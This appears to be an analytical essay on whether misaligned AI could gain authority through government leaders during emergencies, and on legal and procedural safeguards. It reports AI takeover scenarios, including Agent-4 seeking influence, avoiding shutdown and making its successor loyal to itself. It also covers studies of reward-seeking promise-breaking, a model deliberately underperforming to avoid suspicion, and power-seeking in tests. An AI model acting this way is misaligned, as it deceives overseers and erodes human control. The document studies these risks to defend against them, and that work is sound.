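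Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many goals would make influence useful, which suggests such systems could be common. But developers change models gradually, so a model might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to seek influence effectively. He still thought it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default.

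At first, influence-seeking systems would look harmless. Christiano's examples include making "apparently-reasonable policy recommendations in order to be more widely consulted for advice". People would respond to good results by relying on the systems more. Eventually society might depend on them so much that it could not recover if many failed together, and the systems would then have less reason to cooperate. Christiano expected this failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because recovery would first become impossible then. He also described a quieter version in which leaders discover one day that they have only nominal authority over their armies and bureaucracies.

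Emergencies could therefore help a misaligned AI, first by making a leader dependent on its advice and later by making its removal too dangerous. But Christiano was reasoning about future systems and had no cases to cite.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, turns similar ideas into a detailed story. An invented American company, OpenBrain, builds a system called Agent-4 whose aims include continuing its research, gaining influence and avoiding shutdown. Agent-4 mostly does what people ask, partly because they would notice and retrain it if it stopped being useful. It has no reason to escape from its data centre. While it appears loyal, OpenBrain gives it more responsibility, including the design of its successor, Agent-5, which Agent-4 plans to make loyal to itself. In one of the two endings, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, and Agent-5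 goes on to advise the government and win officials' trust.

In the scenario, the White House is preoccupied with a race against China. It draws up plans to use the Defense Production Act to take data centres from other American companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. If the president carried out the plan, a misaligned AI would gain enormous resources without having persuaded anyone to use the Act, because the rivalry with China would be reason enough.

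The scenario is a story built on assumptions, so it can't show how likely any of this is. It also gives a reason to doubt that a president is the easiest target. Agent-4 does its most important work inside the company, where it helps build the next model and few people can follow what it is doing. An AI that could gain control of its developer might later reach the president through an ordinary software contract.

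### What the AI would need

A misaligned AI could steer a government through its leader only if its goals stayed much the same for months, through changes in its instructions and updates to the model. If each new version had a different goal, the influence gained by one version would be of little use to the next.

A misaligned AI's copies would also have to push in the same direction. A government might run thousands of separate sessions a day, many with no memory of the others. If some copies favoured intervention abroad and others opposed it, their effects would partly cancel out. In the scenario *AI 2027*, individual copies of the AI Agent-4 do not mind being shut down, but the copies as a group try to preserve themselves. Nobody knows whether real systems would develop this way.

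Whether an AI system has long-term goals matters because trust takes time to build. A system whose only goal is to complete its current report has no reason to give honest advice today so that a minister will believe it next year.

Finally, its advice would have to be good. Suppose each slanted recommendation has a 3 per cent chance of being detected. The chance that none has been detected is 74 per cent after ten (0.97¹⁰) and 22 per cent after fifty. An AI that wanted to keep its position would therefore have to advise honestly nearly all the time. This limits the harm it could do, but it also means a long record of good advice would not show that its aims were good.

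### What the 2026 evidence shows

Some of these tendencies have appeared in tests. The most detailed study, by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, is about reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model has learned to seek the approval of the automated grader that scores its answers in training, instead of doing what its developers wanted. The two usually look the same because graders mostly reward what developers want.

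To separate them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run and trained copies of each on thousands of invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Others learned the reverse. Each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing its coding task.

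| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise about 87 per cent of the time even before it learned from any of the documents. Its honesty depended heavily on whether it thought honesty would score well. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

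An adviser like this could be dangerous in an emergency because it would be honest about things a minister's staff could check but less reliably honest about the rest. But seeking approval is different from planning to gain power. If the model treated the minister as its grader, it would probably flatter her, and she would end up steering it.

The experiment doesn't show which of these would happen. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake or seek it to protect some other aim, such as by avoiding retraining. Højmark and colleagues note that their method does not distinguish the two, and only the second fits Christiano's account. They also studied a single training run, used mostly short programming tasks, and chose versions of o3 that had not yet had safety training. None of the tests involved advising anyone over weeks or months.

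One case looks more like concealment. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This single example shows that a model can hold back to avoid suspicion within one task. But the model was trying to get away with cheating, which is a much smaller aim than influencing a government.

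Direct tests for power-seeking have found little of it. *SysAdmin* (2026) had seven leading models work as computer system administrators, which gave them many chances to acquire extra access or resist being shut down. An automated judge flagged power-seeking in 1.82 per cent of tasks. Correcting for the judge's mistakes lowered the scores and left 40 confirmed cases. Even a low rate would produce many incidents in a government that used AI for thousands of tasks a day, but these would not amount to a campaign unless they served the same aim.

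A model's reason for seeking power also matters. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) sets out one test for models that choose power when they have no task and another for models that seek it to finish a task. An AI adviser that seeks power to finish a task might ask for access to more databases during an epidemic and lose interest when the epidemic ended, while one that seeks power even without a task would have a reason to keep the access.

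Tests like these can also mislead. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognised a test and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted, so a low score might partly reflect good guessing. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measures whether a model's attitude to risk stays the same when the wording or the kind of decision changes. It warns that if a model's attitude shifts, controlled tests will not predict what the model does in use. Such an inconsistent model would be bad at conspiring, but officials would also have little idea how it would behave in a real crisis.

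In February 2026, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* called the evidence for deliberate scheming by AI limited and often anecdotal. The reward-seeking study has since strengthened that evidence with controlled comparisons, which make it considerably more plausible that a model could behave well only for its assessors. There is still no public evidence of a model that has kept a hidden political aim across many sessions and waited for an opportunity to pursue it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a 2023 review by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none, a judgment that still seems right.

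### Would the leader be worth the trouble?

Working through a leader is unreliable because presidents change their minds, ignore briefings and lose elections. An AI that had spent a year gaining one president's trust might have to start again with the next. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would depend on a personal relationship with one leader, but it matters less if the AI belongs to the office, as the Grand Council did. A leader's erratic behaviour is harder to overcome. An AI could give Trump a proposal without being able to predict how he would respond, since he suspended his own tariffs on the day they took effect.

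Rival AI systems might also expose bad advice. If a president's model recommended a strike and a competitor's model found that the target was a school, the president would have a reason to stop. R. V. Jones did something similar when he contradicted Lindemann about the German rocket. The second system would have to see the original evidence and have different weaknesses, and the president would need time to hear the disagreement, which is the condition least likely to be met in an emergency. Christiano adds that to catch influence-seeking systems, the checker must understand more than the system it is checking. If the checkers are also AI systems, they might seek influence too. Rival systems may not be loyal to the government either. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a scenario that starts from *AI 2027* and changes some of its assumptions, they fight over power.

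In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes having power over people from disempowering them. A good basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but does so with their consent and for their benefit, so the players lose nothing important. An AI that gains influence by giving good advice, such as helping a health minister choose a better vaccination plan, could be like the coach.

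The comparison fails if the AI's aims are hidden, because the minister has consented to advice on vaccination, not to those aims. If the AI gives good advice only to keep her trust, it may also stop once she can no longer do without the system. Still, Bales is right that influence alone is not a disaster. He concludes that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. An AI that slightly changed a few emergency orders would have done something wrong, but people would still be running the country.

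An AI whose influence is visible also risks being removed. The Pentagon replaced Claude after an open disagreement, and a president who caught an AI lying about a war would presumably want to remove it even faster. A misaligned AI would therefore have to avoid attracting attention, so it could only influence decisions where the leader can't tell good advice from bad. In *AI 2027*'s other ending, OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. The scenario about rival AIs assumes instead that Agent-4 would resist.

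Whether a government can remove an AI system depends on how much work it has already handed over to AI. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, Christiano imagined people delegating work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. No government is close to that, and a president who uses a chatbot for second opinions can stop using it.

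## Which safeguards keep decisions with people during an emergency?

A government that can still stop using AI can also make rules about how its leaders use it. The claim that AI gains authority through leaders depends on five conditions: power is concentrated, the leader relies on AI, the AI's advice changes decisions, the system is hard to check or replace, and the reliance lasts. A safeguard has to prevent at least one of these conditions without making the emergency response much slower or worse. It also has to stay in force throughout the emergency, which is hard to guarantee because emergency powers exist to set ordinary rules aside.

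### Limits on the powers themselves

An American emergency can continue for decades because Congress can seldom end one against the president's wishes. *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"* (Aftergood, 2019) describes the ARTICLE ONE Act, under which an emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it. According to Protect Democracy's *The ARTICLE ONE Act*, majorities in both chambers could then extend it for up to a year, and any member could force a vote.

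The law professor Ilya Somin complains in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026) that presidents often try to turn emergency powers into blank checks. He and the legal scholar Joshua Braver would let an emergency declaration last only 10 to 14 days without new legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). Somin would also let courts examine whether sanctions respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat", as the law requires.

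Expiry dates limit how long power stays concentrated and do little to slow the initial response. Protect Democracy's *How the ARTICLE ONE Act fixes a glaring gap in emergency powers* points out that a president would keep full flexibility just after a sudden crisis. That flexibility also means a 30-day limit would not stop a president from following an AI system's advice on the first night. The system could also stay in use after the legal emergency ended, unless legislators gave it an expiry date too.

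An emergency can even delay the deadline meant to limit it. Countable's *Should Congress Reassert its Authority Over National Emergency Declarations?* (2021) describes a 2019 version of the bill under which, if an attack stopped Congress from convening, the 30 days would not begin until it could meet. The exception is sensible, but it removes the deadline when the fewest people can hold the president accountable.

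Strict limits can also leave a government unable to act. All fifty US governors used sweeping emergency measures during COVID-19, and many state legislatures then took powers away from them. *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* (Schwab, 2026) calls this a shortsighted overcorrection. A governor who has to wait for a legislature during a flood may act too late, whether the advice comes from people or from AI.

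Courts often rule only after the emergency has ended. In February 2022 the Canadian government used the Emergencies Act for nine days to end protests that had blocked central Ottawa. Lower courts ruled that it had no legal justification for doing so, and the government says those courts were second-guessing it with hindsight, according to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts’ reasoning ‘neuters’ Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). The Supreme Court has agreed to hear the government's appeal, according to Global News' *Supreme Court to hear federal appeal over use of Emergencies Act*, but had not ruled by October 2026. A judgment that late may deter the next government, but it can't change who made the decisions in 2022.

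In *The Bound Executive*, Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020) surveyed over a hundred countries' responses to the first months of COVID-19. They found that courts, legislatures and regional governments had done a good deal to constrain national leaders, and that some courts had reviewed restrictions on people's rights. *Executive overreach and underreach in the pandemic*, however, argues that parliaments and courts are least keen to take responsibility during emergencies. Even if Ginsburg and Versteeg are right about COVID-19, judges responding to a bank run or a missile attack would not have the months that an epidemic gives them.

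### Decisions reserved for people

The best-known decision that governments reserve for people is whether to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, the leaders of the United States and China, agreed that humans should keep control of that decision. One drawback is that an attack might kill those humans before they could respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this situation, although it reportedly still left the final launch to officers in a bunker.

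Reserving the final decision for a president protects her formal authority but not necessarily her real authority. If she receives an AI system's warning that missiles will land in twelve minutes, she may feel she has no choice. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review addressed part of this problem by committing the country to keeping a human in the loop for actions critical to both informing the president's decision and carrying it out.

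A person overseeing an automated system needs enough information to question its output. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles to Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty. He judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and because ground radar had not confirmed the launch. An officer who saw only an AI's summary of the same warning might have had no reason to disagree.

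O'Keefe (2026) proposes in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that Congress ban AI from whole areas of government until it has approved a particular system. These areas could include criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and the use of troops at home. The president would send Congress a description of the system, its safeguards, its permitted users and its test results. Congress could demand regular reports or add an expiry date. O'Keefe compares this with Senate confirmation, arguing that a system that does the work of a whole department matters at least as much as the person who runs it.

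O'Keefe's proposed ban would stop an agency from relying on an AI system before anyone outside the executive had examined it. He exempts testing and narrow AI systems. He admits that a gridlocked Congress could damage the government's ability to act, and suggests giving Congress a research office with its own AI experts.

In a fast emergency, Congress could help only if it had already approved an AI system. A president without an approved system would ask for a waiver. O'Keefe's model for the ban is the Posse Comitatus Act, which keeps regular troops out of domestic law enforcement unless another law allows it. The Insurrection Act is one such law, and presidents have some discretion over when to invoke it. A similar exception for AI could defeat the purpose of the ban.

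### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures have long given power to agencies that know more than they do. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) uses the law that controls those agencies to suggest when people should let AI systems help govern AI. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary, and it is not about emergencies, but much of it applies to them.

Caputo first suggests delegating authority to AI systems for specific and limited purposes. The US Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and must be especially explicit about questions of great importance. A health minister could similarly let an AI system allocate vaccines to prevent the most deaths, within stated limits, without authorizing it to "manage the epidemic". Caputo thinks people may need to design or closely supervise some things themselves, such as the military's use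 of autonomous AI.

Procedure can also make up for a lack of expertise. A judge who cannot tell whether a pollution limit is right can still ask whether the agency considered all the evidence and gave its real reasons. Caputo would require AI systems to give reasons too. He suggests that researchers might eventually verify an AI system's reasons better than anyone can verify a human official's, by studying the model's internal workings and monitoring the reasoning it writes before answering.

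A model's written reasoning is so far an imperfect guide to how it reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about 25 per cent of the time. Newer models may do better. Officials could test a stated reason by changing the fact that supposedly decided the matter and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

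Emergencies remove much of the protection that rulemaking procedures provide. American agencies can skip public comment when they have "good cause", and the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets most of these procedures, does not cover the president. A written statement of what an AI system may decide is more likely to survive an emergency because someone can draft it in advance.

### Second opinions

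In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed "multiple advocacy", in which officials who disagree argue for their options in front of the president. A custodian, such as the national security adviser, makes sure each official has the information and staff to argue well. George thought the system required advocates with comparable resources, a president who took part, and enough time for debate.

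During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy and his advisers debated in secret for almost a week. He leaned towards an air strike at first but chose a blockade. If he had had only a few hours, he might well have ordered the strike. Multiple advocacy, in which advisers argue for competing options, makes it easier to check advice, but an emergency often doesn't leave enough time for it.

AI could save some of that time by helping each advocate prepare a case. But if the advocates all use the same model, the president may hear the same analysis several times. The custodian could give them models from different suppliers, though these may still make the same mistakes.

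Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a building is a military target, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1 per cent of cases. If half of each model's errors instead come from a cause they share, all three are wrong in 5 per cent of cases.

| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Each model is wrong | 10% | 10% |
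| All three are wrong together | 0.1% | 5% |
| The models disagree | 27% | 14% |

The models with shared errors disagree about half as often as the independent models, so they look more trustworthy, even though they are about fifty times more likely to all give the president the same wrong answer. Resolving disagreements also takes time. With 1,000 proposed targets a day, the independent models would disagree on about 270, which would go to human reviewers.

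Different AI models make some of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Developers train their models on much of the same text, sometimes including output from one another's models.

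A government may also give every model the same faulty record. Three models given the outdated record of the site in Minab could all have proposed the school as a target, and a recent satellite photograph would have been more useful than a fourth model.

Human advisers who work without AI are slower and may make more mistakes, but some of their mistakes will be different from the AI's. They also keep up skills that the government would need if the AI system failed. In a crisis, their superiors will be tempted to make them use the faster tools, so a government should probably reserve such a team for a few decisions that it cannot reverse.

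### Records and deliberate delay

Software can log everything a leader asks an AI and everything the AI answers, adding almost no delay. The log would help investigators work out whether the AI's advice changed a decision, especially if the leader had noted an initial view before asking, though it would not stop a bad decision at the time.

The executive might classify or delete the log, and a leader could avoid it by using a personal phone. An independent inspector could hold a sealed copy in case the original is deleted. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, ask whether government AI could automatically send real-time updates to congressional committees. These updates might reveal a problem while Congress could still act.

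Niu also proposes recording what the AI left out. For each important answer, the system would list the documents it used, those it found but excluded, and passages it cut for length, with a reason for each exclusion. Reviewers could then see whether it kept dropping the same kind of evidence. But the list can't include documents the search never found, such as a warning worded differently from the minister's question. Reviewers would have to sample the rest of the collection to find such documents.

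Niu would also make some decisions harder to approve. Before signing a high-stakes draft, an official would have to ask for more evidence, inspect the draft's sources or write down her reasons. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested similar measures on 199 people. They reduced over-reliance on AI more than simple explanations did, but participants liked the most effective measures least.

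Only some orders should be delayed, because a ten-minute pause on each of 400 orders would take about 67 hours of an official's time. An urgent order that a government can reverse, such as closing a border, could take effect at once and lapse after a day unless someone had reviewed it. That would not work for a missile launch, which cannot be reversed.

Niu's other proposals take less time during a crisis. The system would attach a counter-argument to every recommendation, and the official would record why she accepted one or the other. The counter-argument should come from a different model, which can write it in seconds, or from a person, because the model that made the recommendation is likely to miss the same evidence twice. Niu also proposes an independent safety office with the power to block a system's release, and would judge its independence by whether it had ever delayed or blocked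 one. Even a good office would face heavy pressure to approve an urgent update during a war.

Niu accepts that checking and dissent slow work down. Companies have little incentive to add such delays, so Niu expects that governments will have to require them through regulation and their own purchasing rules.

### Practising without AI

A government can also reduce its dependence on AI by rehearsing emergencies without it. It could cut off a crisis team's AI for a day without warning and measure how many decisions the team still makes and how good they are. The exercise takes staff time in calm periods but causes no delay during an emergency, and an emergency order cannot undo practice the team has already had.

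Irish hospitals had to work without their computers in May 2021, when a ransomware attack shut down the health service's systems. Staff kept many services running with pen and paper, but hospitals cancelled large numbers of appointments. Rehearsing a shutdown can reveal such limits before lives depend on them. It will not help much with tasks that people could never do fast enough, such as intercepting missiles. In a long war, commanders may also stop the rehearsals to save time, even as they become more dependent on AI.

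### Limits set by the developer

Developers can also restrict governments by training a model to refuse certain work or by forbidding that work in a contract, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. These limits can check a leader. Without them, as O'Keefe points out, AI systems could lack the values and legal duties that lead some soldiers and civil servants to resist abuses. A model's refusal also takes effect immediately, so it could stop an illegal order long before a court heard the case.

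The objection to letting companies set these limits is that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. A company that forbids a lawful use is deciding a public question privately, and it can change that decision in its next model. It may also fail to foresee a legitimate need. During a nerve gas attack, for instance, a model might refuse to help doctors because their questions resembled a terrorist's. O'Keefe and colleagues add that an enemy might learn to exploit limits that commanders cannot easily override.

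A legislature could answer much of the objection by setting the limits itself and requiring developers to build them in, so that developers would be enforcing a public rule. In an emergency, the executive branch could still try to escape the limits by threatening the developer or switching to another one, though retraining or replacing a model takes longer than suspending a clause in a contract.

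But refusals do little to prevent bad advice. A model that refuses to choose targets can still mislead a president about what the enemy intends. And if the company alone sets the limits, control may pass from the leader to the company instead of to the public.

### When limits on AI cost lives

In 2022 some AI safety researchers argued that the world had come closest to catastrophe when leaders had to decide quickly and with little foresight, as in the Cuban missile crisis. They proposed AI that could forecast world events, suggest points leaders had overlooked and find inconsistencies in their thinking. They called the idea tentative, because such research might also speed up the development of more dangerous AI. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, argue for building tools like these sooner, so that people can use them to manage the risks of AI itself.

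Slow decisions can do great harm. Britain's COVID-19 inquiry cited a modelled estimate that locking down a week earlier in March 2020 would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. With a better forecast, ministers might have acted sooner, though they could also have ignored it.

A safeguard saves lives overall if the errors it catches would kill more people than the delay it causes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people die for each day of delay, and that an AI's plan has a 2 per cent chance of containing a mistake that would kill 10,000. A check that reduces this chance to 0.5 per cent saves 150 lives on average, so it is worth doing if it takes one day but not two. Checks that a government can finish before the emergency, such as testing the model and rehearsing without it, do better on this measure because they don't delay the response.

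### The dispute over ceding decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much decision-making people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars and think that once AI has proved better than people at preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

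Mills also cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favoured giving AI control of "life-critical" decisions and said society would need time to adapt. Amodei has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many decisions, even if the decisions are worse as a result. Alexandr Wang of Meta opposed any "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said people should have agency over the future.

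Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also accused rivals of "vibes-based" positioning because they too were automating more and more work (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its report.

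Observers disagree about the denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, and Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, rejects the denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public statements. Mowshowitz also thinks the critics have no workable plan for keeping people in control of superintelligent AI, apart from not building it.

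Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, says there is a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take over more and more of the work of running governments and companies. He opposes this shift and says people accept it because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”* (2026). In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Ball expects much AI policy to be made amid one urgent problem after another. If so, governments could hand decisions to AI during emergencies without ever choosing to do so as a general policy.

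Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is hard to apply in an emergency. Allocating ventilators looks like a task, but whoever sets the rule decides which patients to save first. The comparison with cars is also weak. Regulators can count crashes over millions of journeys, and nearly everyone agrees that cars should not crash. A president considering a blockade has few precedents, and voters disagree about how much risk of war is acceptable. Good test results could therefore justify letting AI intercept missiles or isolate a failing power line long before they could justify letting it decide whether to go to war.
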